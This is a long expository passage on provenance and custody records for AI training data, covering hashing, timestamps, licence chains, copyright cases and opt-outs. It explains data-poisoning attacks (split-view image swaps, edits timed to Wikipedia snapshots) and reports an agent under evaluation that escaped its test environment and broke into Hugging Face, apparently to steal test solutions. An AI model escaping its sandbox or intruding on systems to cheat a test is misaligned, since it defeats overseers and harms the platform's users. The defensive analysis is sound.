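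Replacing even smaller shares of a dataset can do damage. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen image. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

Their fix is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image beside its address, so that the download program can discard any image that no longer matches. Hashes help only if they cover the images themselves and somebody checks them. Two of the oldest datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. LAION had released hashes of the addresses and captions, which can't detect changes to the images.

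By May 2024, six datasets had published hashes of their images, and the researchers had added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they saw. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

A developer that runs its own crawler can create the same gap. Suppose its staff approved a list of websites in March and the crawler reached some of them in August. The content may have changed in between, so the staff should review the captured copy instead of the live page.

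### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second attack, frontrunning, works on datasets built from scheduled snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but snapshots are taken on schedule whether or not anyone has checked the latest edits. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently, even if a volunteer removes the edit from the site ten minutes later.

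Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, copies the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs run in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in a fixed order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. The start time is public and the pace barely changes. An attacker can therefore estimate when the copying will reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

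Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and the bracketed term is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. If that was five hours and ten minutes, the attacker can expect about the same again. Wikimedia doesn't publish the time at which each article is copied, but the public edit history narrows it down.

Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, and one who edits too early risks having the edit reverted first, although about 32% of reversions take more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who balanced these risks could poison 6.5% of English articles. They tested this only on past records and made no edits. Limits on how fast one account can edit would lower the figure, and repeated attempts on the same article could raise it. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were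 easier to poison than the English one, and the median share of articles that could be poisoned was 8.2%.

Hashing the snapshot doesn't help here, because the hash would match the poisoned text. The proposed fixes change the timing instead. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole run. If vandalism takes an average of Δ hours to catch and the run takes T hours, this protects a share of 1 − Δ/T of the articles, or about 90% for Δ = 2.5 and T = 24. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

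Rarely watched articles would remain exposed, as would any article whose poisoned text looks fine to a human reader. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the schedule. Without waiting for a change, a developer can record the revision number and age of every Wikipedia article it collects, set aside any revision less than a day old, and check later whether editors reverted it.

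### What to capture from each source

The four sources in the example corpus need different records because different people can confirm what arrived. The developer should hash the material from all four on arrival, before cleaning it.

| Source | What to capture | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 crawled pages | Raw bytes, address and redirects, time, the server's response code and headers, the crawler's version and network address, the site's crawling rules and stated reuse terms | The crawler's operator |
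| 200,000 licensed documents | Files as delivered, the publisher's own list with hashes, edition, contract number, time | The publisher for what it sent, the developer for what it received |
| 50,000 user documents | Uploaded bytes, time, account number, the consent text and settings in force | The developer's upload service, which also gives the user a receipt |
| 50,000 model-written documents | Full prompt and output, exact model version, settings, time, hashes of any documents in the prompt | The model's provider if it offers signatures, otherwise the developer |

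The crawler hashes the raw bytes of each page, then writes and signs an entry containing that hash and the other details. Web archives already do much of this, using a standard file format called WARC to store each request and response with its date and, usually, a hash. Common Crawl publishes its archives in this format. A developer would mainly have to add the signature and a date from a source outside the company.

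The server's response matters because a site may return a login page or an error message instead of an article. Some sites also send crawlers different text from what they show people, so the entry needs the crawler's version and network address.

Crawl logs are hard to verify because websites don't sign their pages. HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic, assures the crawler that it has reached the right server, but it doesn't produce proof for a third party. The crawler and the server share the key that protects the page in transit, so either could have written the page. A developer could therefore invent a page and log it as crawled, and nothing in the entry would show it. The best check available is an independent copy, either from a public archive or from an auditor's own crawler visiting a random sample of the same addresses on the same day.

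Licensed documents are easier, because the publisher and the developer have different interests and can both sign for the delivery, as police officers do when they hand over a seized phone. If the publisher lists 200,000 files and the developer counts 199,640, they discover the discrepancy that day. Once both have signed the same Merkle root, neither can revise the record of the delivery alone.

Few users have signing keys, so the developer effectively signs for both sides of an upload. A receipt with the hash and time gives the user some evidence. Hashes can also reveal short private texts. Anyone who suspects that a document reads "my PIN is" followed by four digits can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it, and keeping the salt secret. If the user later withdraws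 consent, the developer deletes the document and the salt but leaves the hash in the tree. Proofs about other documents still work, and nobody can connect the remaining hash to the text.

Salting can prevent outsiders from checking whether a dataset contains their work. A novelist can hash her book and ask for proof that the hash is absent from a sorted tree, but this doesn't work if the developer has mixed a number she doesn't know into the hash. It therefore makes sense to salt private uploads and leave published works unsalted.

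Model-written text is hard to recreate, so a lost output may be impossible to recover. The same prompt often produces different wording, and small numerical differences between machines can change the output even when the settings are identical. A model's name is also not enough to identify the version that produced the text, because providers may update the model behind a name such as "latest".

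### Dates that nobody can backdate

The developer can put any date it likes on its own signed entries. A timestamp authority, a separate organisation with a trusted clock, can provide an independent date. The developer sends it a hash of the document, and the authority adds the time, signs both and sends them back without seeing the document itself. Internet engineers standardised this exchange in 2001. In the European Union, the law presumes that a timestamp from a qualified authority shows the right date, so anyone who disputes the date has to disprove it.

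Each evening, the developer can build one Merkle tree from the day's pages and have only the root timestamped, so it doesn't need a separate timestamp for every document. Its crawler collects 700,000 pages in the 184 days from March to August, or about 3,800 a day, so the proof for any page is 12 hashes plus that day's timestamp.

A corrupt or hacked authority could still sign a false date. One protection is to publish the hash so widely that nobody can withdraw it. Every week since 1995, the company Surety has printed a hash covering its customers' documents in the classified section of the *New York Times*, so a forger would have to replace every library's copy of the newspaper to backdate a document.

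Public append-only logs do the same online. The best-known are Certificate Transparency logs, which list the certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. The log's operator adds each new entry to the end of a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Anyone who kept last week's root can ask for a short proof that today's tree begins with the same entries. If the operator has changed or removed any of those entries, or inserted a new one among them, no valid proof exists. The operator could still show one tree to an auditor and another to everyone else, so independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

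A log also solves a problem with private timestamps, which would let a developer timestamp two versions of its August record, one with a pirated library and one without, and produce whichever suited it a year later. If the developer must enter its roots in a public log under its own name, an auditor can see that there were two and ask for both records.

Carlini and colleagues suggest such logs for datasets. Their simpler fixes assume that whoever maintains the index is honest and hasn't been hacked. With a log of addresses, captions and hashes, users could detect if a compromised maintainer sent one of them a different index from everyone else.

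A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, but not that it was new. A developer could fetch a page in March and log it in June. Developers usually have more reason to backdate a record, for instance to make it seem that they fetched a page before its site banned crawlers, and an outside timestamp prevents that.

### What strict hashes cost

A strict hash check fails if a file changes at all, and most changes on the web are harmless. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, an image dataset downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites had resized, cropped or recompressed many of the online images that didn't match. Someone who downloaded the dataset in 2023 and enforced the hashes would have discarded 62%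 of the images still available, possibly without excluding any poisoned ones.

Ordinary web pages are probably less stable. A page may show a new advert, a visitor count or the current time, so two visits a second apart can return different bytes.

Developers can match images more loosely with a perceptual hash, which is computed from an image's general appearance and stays about the same when someone resizes the image. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image that keeps the original's perceptual hash, so a loose match can't show that an image is safe. Reviewers can still use the hashes to find the images that have changed the most and check those first. For text, the developer can store a second hash that covers only the main article, without menus and adverts, along with the version of the program that extracted the article.

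The conflict between strictness and waste arises mainly when people have to fetch the data again. A developer that keeps the bytes from the first visit can check them against a strict hash for as long as it likes without losing any data. Storage is no obstacle for the example corpus, since 700,000 pages at 100 kilobytes each take up 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

The obstacles to storing pages are legal. A stored page may contain a copyrighted article, or a home address that its owner has since taken down. European copyright law allows research organisations to keep copies made for text and data mining in order to verify their results. Others relying on the law's general mining exception may keep copies only as long as the mining requires, which may not include an audit three years later. Data protection law also limits how long a company may hold personal data.

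A developer that has to delete a page can keep the page's hash. If a publisher later produces an exact copy of the file, the hash will confirm that it was in the corpus. But an auditor can no longer read the page to check whether it was poisoned or contained a test question. Instead of keeping only the hash, the developer could seal the raw bytes with an outside archive that opens them only for an audit or a court, though the archive would need its own legal basis to hold them.

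### Hosting platforms as custodians

Many datasets are stored on a hosting platform for most of the time they exist, and the platform is their custodian during that time. Users depend on it to stop unauthorised people from changing files and, for private datasets, from reading them. Anyone with an earlier hash of a file can detect a change, but copying a file doesn't alter it, so the only evidence that someone read it is in the access logs. Undetected changes are the greater danger for the million training documents, while undetected reading is the greater danger for the 500 test questions.

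Hugging Face faced both dangers in July 2026. An AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers.

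A fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test's challenges and solutions. The agent also read operational records of search queries.

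According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the intruder reached an internal database and a few source-code repositories as well as those five datasets, and obtained write permission. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, and no database writes from the machines it examined.

Hugging Face reached these findings by matching its platform's logs with the agent's own logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine that the agent had used as a base. From these it reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Getting the agent's logs was partly luck, and the count covers only the actions that investigators could recover. "No evidence of tampering" therefore means that the company found none in the surviving logs. It used a stronger phrase, "verified clean", for its software packages and container images.

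Users could check some of this for themselves. Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git, a version-control system that computes an identifier for each version from its contents. A developer can confirm that a fresh download is the same version as before 9 July without relying on the company's logs, but only if they recorded the identifier before that date. The record has to be kept separately from the dataset, because an intruder with write access could replace both a file and the hash listed beside it.

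Platforms could protect their access logs by giving an outside party a daily hash of them, as the Hinton laboratory could have done with its logbook. But part of the record will often belong to someone else. In this case, OpenAI had the logs of the evaluation itself. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted OpenAI's brief account with Hugging Face's 23-page report. OpenAI had promised a technical report, but Dubach had found none by 16 August.

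Hugging Face also made its corrections much as they should be made in a custody log. On 30 July it replaced its description of the files as answer keys with the more cautious statement about an apparent link. Dubach argues that a dated correction preserves a record of what an organisation knew at each point, which a silent edit would have destroyed.

### Data collected without records

Suppose the developer finds 100,000 more pages that a former employee crawled in 2019 and saved as plain text, without addresses, response headers, hashes or dates. The developer can hash them today to detect any later changes, but their history before then remains undocumented.

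If the pages' URLs survive, the Wayback Machine or Common Crawl may have dated copies from around the time of collection. A matching copy shows that an independent archive captured the same text on a known date, but a mismatch proves little because the page may have changed between the two visits. If 60,000 of 100,000 pages match, only the developer's own account supports the other 40,000, and the developer has to decide whether they are worth keeping.

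Checking for tampering is easier when someone has kept the original bytes, as two of the image datasets show. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already carried out a split-view attack. For Conceptual Captions 3M, they could compare the images with the original files, and the one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator serving adverts. For LAION-400M, nobody had saved the original images, only numerical summaries of their content, so no one can now compare the images byte for byte with what the makers saw. Judged by those summaries, about 175 million of the 408 million images had changed within five months of release. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains and saw nothing malicious.

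The developer may also never learn which consent text a user saw in 2019, or what prompt produced a document if the model has since been withdrawn. It can still record what it believes, as long as the entry has the date it was written and cites the evidence. Dating the entry 2019 would repeat what someone did when they filled in the blank lines of the Hinton logbook.

Inspecting a finished model can't make up for missing records either. A US intelligence research programme spent several years on ways to find and remove hidden malicious behaviour in trained models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that removing such behaviour completely is an unsolved problem, and that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be feasible. It also concludes that vetting all the outside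 data and models an organisation uses is impractical for any single organisation. If the developer has already trained a model on the 2019 pages, it can leave the 40,000 pages it can't trace out of the next version of the corpus, but it can't be sure what the existing model learned from them.

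## Recording the right to use each item

A developer can prove that a publisher's file arrived on 3 May and has not changed since, and still have no right to train on it. That right comes from outside the developer, through contracts, consent forms and statutes, and no one can grant rights they do not hold.

### Licences as a chain of title

Land buyers have the same problem. A forged deed invalidates every sale after it, even if the later parties were honest, and the US county offices that file deeds generally don't check whether the sellers owned what they sold. Buyers therefore pay for a title search, which traces the deeds back through earlier sales, and usually for insurance against anything the search misses.

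Suppose one publisher in the example corpus licensed a novel whose author signed her contract in 2009. The contract gave the publisher the right to sell the book in print and as an e-book, but did not mention training. The publisher may have had no training right to sell. If so, its licence gives the developer no right to train on this book, even if both contracts are genuine, signed and timestamped. The publisher's signature proves who claimed the right, but not that the publisher held it. In 2024 HarperCollins asked authors one by one whether to include their books in a three-year training licence, so at least one large publisher did not assume that its old contracts were enough.

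Under US copyright law, a developer that copies a book under a false licence can still infringe copyright even if it believed the licence was valid, though a court may reduce the damages if the developer had no reason to know otherwise. Developers therefore ask suppliers to promise that they hold the rights and to cover the losses if they don't, but this promise doesn't give the developer the missing right.

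A rights entry should name the work and edition, the person who granted the right, and the earlier contract that gave that person the right. It should also record the permitted uses, the countries covered, the start and end dates, any conditions, and a hash of the contract. Most of the 700,000 crawled pages have no licence, so their entries should state which legal exception the developer relies on and the country where it made the copy.

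### How reliable licence labels are

The largest early check of dataset licences covered 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Developers use these for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behaviour they want. For each dataset, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face, the index Papers with Code and in the original paper. They accepted a licence only if the dataset's creators had given it to the data itself, since many repositories have a licence that covers only the code. Where several licences applied, they used the strictest. They then compared their result with the label on each site:

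| Site | No licence stated | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The last column counts a missing label as more permissive than a ban on commercial use, so it is easy to misread. Hugging Face had a licence label for 569 of the datasets. By the audit's counts, 260 of those labels were in the right category, 288 were too permissive and 21 were too strict. The 288 include 164 labels on datasets for which the auditors found no licence from the creators, and 122 that allowed commercial use of datasets whose creators had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use. Contributors had often labelled the data with the code's licence.

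Some of the 122 are debatable. Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3% of the licences they recorded, but may not bind someone who got the output from a third party.

Careful reading cut the share of datasets without a known licence to about 31%. But the auditors compared labels with the creators' own statements and assumed that the creators had rights in the data. If someone copied 10,000 newspaper articles into a dataset and released it under an open licence, a label repeating that licence would count as correct. To check whether the creator had the right to release the articles, the auditors would have had to trace them back to the newspapers.

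Later studies follow licences from datasets into models and then into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) started from 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, linked them through the dataset names in the models' metadata, and scanned the licence files of GitHub applications that used the models. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, restrictive terms disappeared because the application had a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for machine learning, some of which prohibit uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of those steps.

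A chain can have a permissive label at every step and still lack what the licence requires. Licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any reuse, provided that each copy includes the licence text and copyright notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and checked whether the 28,724 with permissive labels at every step also included the text and notices. If an item is labelled "MIT" but lacks them, the next user cannot meet the licence's main condition.

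These studies can follow only the links that people declare, and few model makers name their datasets. Other links are hard to see. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) notes that obligations can pass through fine-tuning and merging, and that one model may depend on another without containing any of its files. The example corpus has this kind of link to another model, which wrote 50,000 of the documents and whose provider has its own terms. It is also unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. If it doesn't, some of the terms lost along the way may never have applied to the model.

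### The Data and Trust Alliance standards

In November 2023 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies including IBM, Pfizer and Walmart, proposed eight kinds of information that should accompany a dataset. The first two columns below summarise the definitions in *AI Transparency* (Nicastro, 2023).

| Standard | What the supplier enters | What the buyer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
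| Source | The person, organisation, system or device the data came from | That this source supplied it |
| Lineage | Identifiers of the datasets that make up this one | That the list is complete |
| Legal rights | The laws that apply, required attributions, copyright or trademark | That whoever granted a right held it |
| Privacy and protection | Types of sensitive data and any protective techniques | That the supplier missed nothing sensitive |
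| Generation date | When the dataset was created | The date, unless an outsider stamped it |
| Data type | The type of data and how it is organised | Little, because the buyer can inspect the files |
| Generation method | Data mining, machine generation, sensors and so on | That text marked as human is not a model's |
| Intended use and restrictions | Permitted purposes and people who should not have access | That earlier holders obeyed the restrictions |

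The alliance handed its version 1.0.0 to OASIS, a standards body, where a committee began meeting in 2025. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, by the committee's co-chair, Bobbit, describes a baseline set of fields that includes a unique identifier, the issuer, processing and storage locations, and licensing rules. Version 1.0.0 also has a field for where the consent documents are kept. That field may be the most valuable to an auditor, who can open the documents instead of relying on a summary. The committee finished a draft on 7 May 2026 and took comments until 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

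Software can check that a supplier filled in the required fields, that dates are in the right format and that identifiers resolve, but it cannot check who owns the data. Most of the evidence that the standards work concerns speed. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* cites an IBM test in which the time needed to clear data for use fell by 58% for third-party data and by 62% for IBM's own. Making the licence field easier to find will speed up clearance whether or not the licence is valid.

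The standards do make gaps in the record easier to see. Michael Meehan, a lawyer at one of the alliance's member companies, told the privacy association IAPP that data brokers who combine data from many sources should pass on a label for every earlier stage. A buyer could then notice a missing label and refuse the data, but would still have to read the contracts behind the labels.

Granularity is a bigger problem for text. In 2023 the alliance's policy director told CMS Critic that the standards applied to whole datasets, not to rows or tables. The OASIS charter extends them to tables and columns, which suits a bank that keeps customers' names in one column and their balances in another. But a text corpus is typically a single column of documents with a million rows, so a label on the column covers every document. If the developer gave its 200,000 licensed documents one label, nobody could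 use it to tell one publisher's documents from another's. The simplest remedy is to treat each delivery as a separate dataset with its own identifier and list those identifiers in the corpus's lineage field.

### Apache Sourcelume

Sourcelume is open-source software for publishing this kind of record. It became a top-level project on 27 August 2026, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026). Its first record type, the ProvenanceRecord, describes a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licensing in a machine-readable format. A registry stores each record under a permanent identifier.

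The second type, the TrainingProvenanceRecord, describes a model. The model's producer lists the dataset records it trained on by their identifiers, with the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read) from each and its share of the total. The producer also chooses one of three disclosure settings:

- **complete**: the list covers all the training data
- **partial**: the producer has left some of it out
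- **undisclosed**: the producer does not reveal the data

Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026), in *Tiny model, full provenance*, state that Sourcelume does not decide whether anyone's licensing claims are true. They compare the model record to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, and argue that others can check a claim once it has a standard form and a fixed address. They tried the dataset record on a Danish training corpus, DFM Mímir, and verified the entries against tables in the corpus's report. This showed that the format could hold real information, but the makers of the corpus had supplied the information in both the entries and the tables.

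"Complete" is therefore the producer's own claim, and Sourcelume would accept it even if the developer had trained on 60,000 unrecorded documents. The token counts allow a rough check. If the developer has announced that it trained on 1 billion tokens but the listed datasets total 940 million, the missing 60 million need an explanation, perhaps that it trained on some documents twice. A developer willing to lie could adjust the figures, but "complete" is still a definite public statement, which a court can test against internal files more easily than a phrase such as "publicly available sources". Most commercial developers would probably choose "partial", and a novelist can learn almost nothing from that setting alone.

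### How Bartz v. Anthropic turned on acquisition

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. Anthropic had first downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a central digital library and drew on it for training.

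Judge William Alsup ruled on these acts separately in June 2025. He held that training on the books and scanning the purchased books were both fair use, a US exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Buying a printed copy later would not remove liability for pirating the book, though it might affect the damages.

Two files with the same words could have different legal statuses in Anthropic's library. A hash of the cleaned text would not distinguish them, but an acquisition record would if it included the source of each copy and the date Anthropic got it.

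Records also determined which authors and publishers could benefit. The class covered only books that had a standard identifying number and were registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. These requirements and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million copies to about 482,000 works. Alsup left out books from a third pirated collection, Books3, whose files were harder to match to titles and owners. Poor records thus protected the company that held them, which gives developers a reason to keep poor records unless somebody requires better ones.

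The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that rightsholders will get about $3,000 per book and had claimed about 91% of the books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books that is roughly $362 million to $72 billion, so both sides had reason to avoid a trial.

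The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. It released only claims about past conduct, not claims about the models' outputs.

The agreed list of works did not settle who owned the rights to each one. An author and a publisher may both claim the same book and disagree about how to split the payment. According to the settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, claimants who can't resolve this themselves can go to a neutral official appointed by the court, and disputed books are left out of the first round of payments. The administrator planned to pay about 70% of each award in that round, in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest is due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

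### Whether training needs permission

Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Alsup's view of training, and other judges have reasoned differently. US courts weigh four factors when deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also ruled for the developer on training, but his reason was that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He suggested that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books. He also judged the download from pirate libraries together with the training it was meant for, whereas Alsup had judged the pirated library separately. In an earlier case, *Thomson Reuters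 v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected fair use for Ross, which had used a competitor's material to train a legal search tool that did not generate text. Ross appealed the ruling.

Developers argue that training extracts patterns from a text without republishing it, much as a person learns to write by reading. They add that nobody could negotiate with the owner of every web page, and that a licensing requirement would favour the few companies able to pay. Rightsholders reply that developers copy whole works for profit, that a market for training licences already exists, and that unpaid copying destroys it. Matulionyte (2026) counts over forty legal actions filed by rightsholders in the United States, and points out that they can neither enforce their rights nor sell licences without knowing whether a developer has used their work.

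Licences for large catalogues exist, which weakens the argument that licensing is impossible, but there is no comparable market for the millions of small sites in a crawl. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that some training will be fair use and some won't, and that knowingly using pirated sources should count against a developer without deciding the case. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether AI training is fair use.

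Courts elsewhere are also divided. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. That month the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The photo agency Getty Images had already dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that it had happened in the United Kingdom.

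A developer cannot know which of these views will prevail, so it is safest to record the facts that are relevant under each: where every copy came from, when and in which country the developer made it, what the training was for, and whether a licence was on offer at the time.

### Opt-outs

European Union law lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. Many sites use robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Research organisations have a separate exception that rightsholders can't opt out of.

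Whether an opt-out is valid can depend on when the item was copied. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from an agency's site in 2021. The site's terms barred automated programs, but in ordinary English. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against him, partly because he had not shown that software in 2021 could recognize such a sentence as an opt-out. Models can easily do so now, so the same words might be a valid opt-out for a crawl in 2026.

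Opt-outs have also spread quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a later audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that within about a year, sites had placed full robots.txt restrictions on more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web corpus. For text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%. A developer that saves only a site's current robots.txt can't show what the file allowed on the day of the crawl.

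The deeper weakness is that robots.txt applies to a website rather than to a work. A newspaper can block crawlers from its own site but not from copies of its articles on a forum. To honour the newspaper's wishes everywhere, the developer needs an identifier for each article and a way to find its copies.

### Corpora built only from open licences

Developers can avoid most of these disputes by using only public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They accepted only licences that allow anyone to use, change and share a work for any purpose, which ruled out "non-commercial" and "no derivatives" terms.

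Kandpal and colleagues worried mainly about licence laundering, in which someone reposts another person's work under a licence that the owner never gave. They left out several existing datasets whose labels they could not trust, including a large collection of YouTube transcripts. Instead, they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material. For web pages, they searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons licences and then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text. They kept only the 537 where the licence clearly covered all the text on the site. Relying on the licence marker alone would have let in the other 463. They still warn that some mislabelled works may have got through.

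The *KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) takes a narrower approach. Its more than 132 million documents come from 16 sources and are mostly government and legal material, such as court filings, patents and regulations. Its compilers checked for both copyright and contract terms that might restrict use. They also released the original files with their provenance, so outsiders can compare the cleaned text with the originals. An early KL3M model was the first language model certified by Fairly Trained, a non-profit that checks whether developers had consent for their training data.

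To measure how using only openly licensed text affects performance, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models scored about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, with better results on code and weaker ones on everyday common sense. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, did clearly better, but its makers had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the gap reflects the quantity of data as well as licensing. In a fairer test with small models and equal amounts of text, models trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on KL3M and other openly licensed collections. Models trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl not screened for licences, still did better overall than the Common Pile models.

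At that scale, the loss in quality was modest, and the shortage of text was the bigger problem. The 2-trillion-token run already had to repeat data, and leading developers train on far more. The shortage also varies by type of text. Governments publish plenty of regulations, but hardly any recent novels have an open licence.

### Withdrawing 20,000 documents

Suppose a publisher that supplied 20,000 of the 200,000 licensed documents ends its contract and asks the developer to stop using them. The developer needs these fields to find everything affected:

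| Field | What it finds | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract number and the publisher's own item numbers | The licensed files | 20,000 |
| Hash of each delivered file, linked to later versions | Cleaned and shortened copies | 20,000 or more |
| Hash of the main text, with a search for near copies | The same works in crawled pages and user uploads | 1,800 and 40 |
| Hashes of documents used in prompts | Model-written documents based on the withdrawn ones | 600 |
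| List of deleted duplicates, with the rights to each | Copies of the same works from other suppliers | 300 |
| Storage locations and recipients | Backups and copies sent to contractors | 3 places |
| Training runs that used each version | Models that have already learned from the documents | 2 |

The contract number identifies most of the publisher's documents. Without it, the developer would have to remove all 200,000 licensed documents or read them to find the publisher's. An exact hash would miss most of the 1,800 crawled copies. Tracing the 600 model-written documents depends on links the developer made when it created those documents.

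Developers can easily forget to keep a list of duplicates. If two publishers supplied the same article, the developer may have kept the first copy and deleted the second. If the first publisher later withdraws its permission, the developer can restore the second copy, but only if it recorded that the second publisher had also granted the right to use the article.

A developer that finds a copy must still check whether it has to delete it. The crawled pages were not obtained under this contract. If 500 of the 1,800 come from pirate sites, the developer should remove those, but the others may be extracts that the publisher posted publicly. A model-written summary may contain none of the original's protected wording, although the contract could still forbid keeping it. For openly licensed works, an author can stop offering a Creative Commons licence but cannot revoke it for people who already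 rely on it.

Suppose the developer removes the 20,000 licensed documents, the 500 pirated pages and the 600 model-written texts, then publishes a new root for the remaining 978,900 documents, with a dated list of what it removed and why. The publisher can ask for proof that its exact files are absent from the new tree. No hash can prove that the developer has also erased its backups, so the publisher has to accept a signed statement or send someone to check.

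The two existing models are the hardest part, because they have already learned from the documents and retraining them may cost far more than the licence did. A contract should therefore state in advance whether withdrawal applies only to future training. Regulators can go further. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had trained on users' pictures. According to the IAPP, one reason was that the company could not show in which states it had obtained valid consent. Recording each user's state when they agreed might have limited the order to some of the photos.

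## Recording every change made to the data

To remove the publisher's 20,000 documents, the developer needed to know what its engineers had made from each one. A forensic record has no field for this, because nobody is supposed to make new versions of the evidence. The copy of a suspect's phone must have the same hash at trial as when the technician made it. Cleaning alone would change the hash of most training documents, and engineers may later translate them or have a model rewrite them.

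A custody rule for data has to allow all this. A workable version is that engineers may change a document as long as they keep the earlier version, or at least its hash, and record what they did. How well an auditor can check the record depends on the change:

| Change | What the record must keep | Can an auditor repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Hashes of the rejected documents, the rule, the program's version | Yes, on the same input |
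| Deduplication | Every copy, and which one the engineers kept | Yes, on the same input |
| Translation | Hash of the original, the translator's name or the model's version | Roughly, since a second translation will use other words |
| Mixing | Share of each source, and the number that started the program's random choices | Yes, with that number |
| Rewriting by a model | Source documents, full prompt, exact model version, output | Rarely |

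### Entities, activities and agents

The vocabulary MLCommons recommends for such records comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) and has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a printed book. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program.

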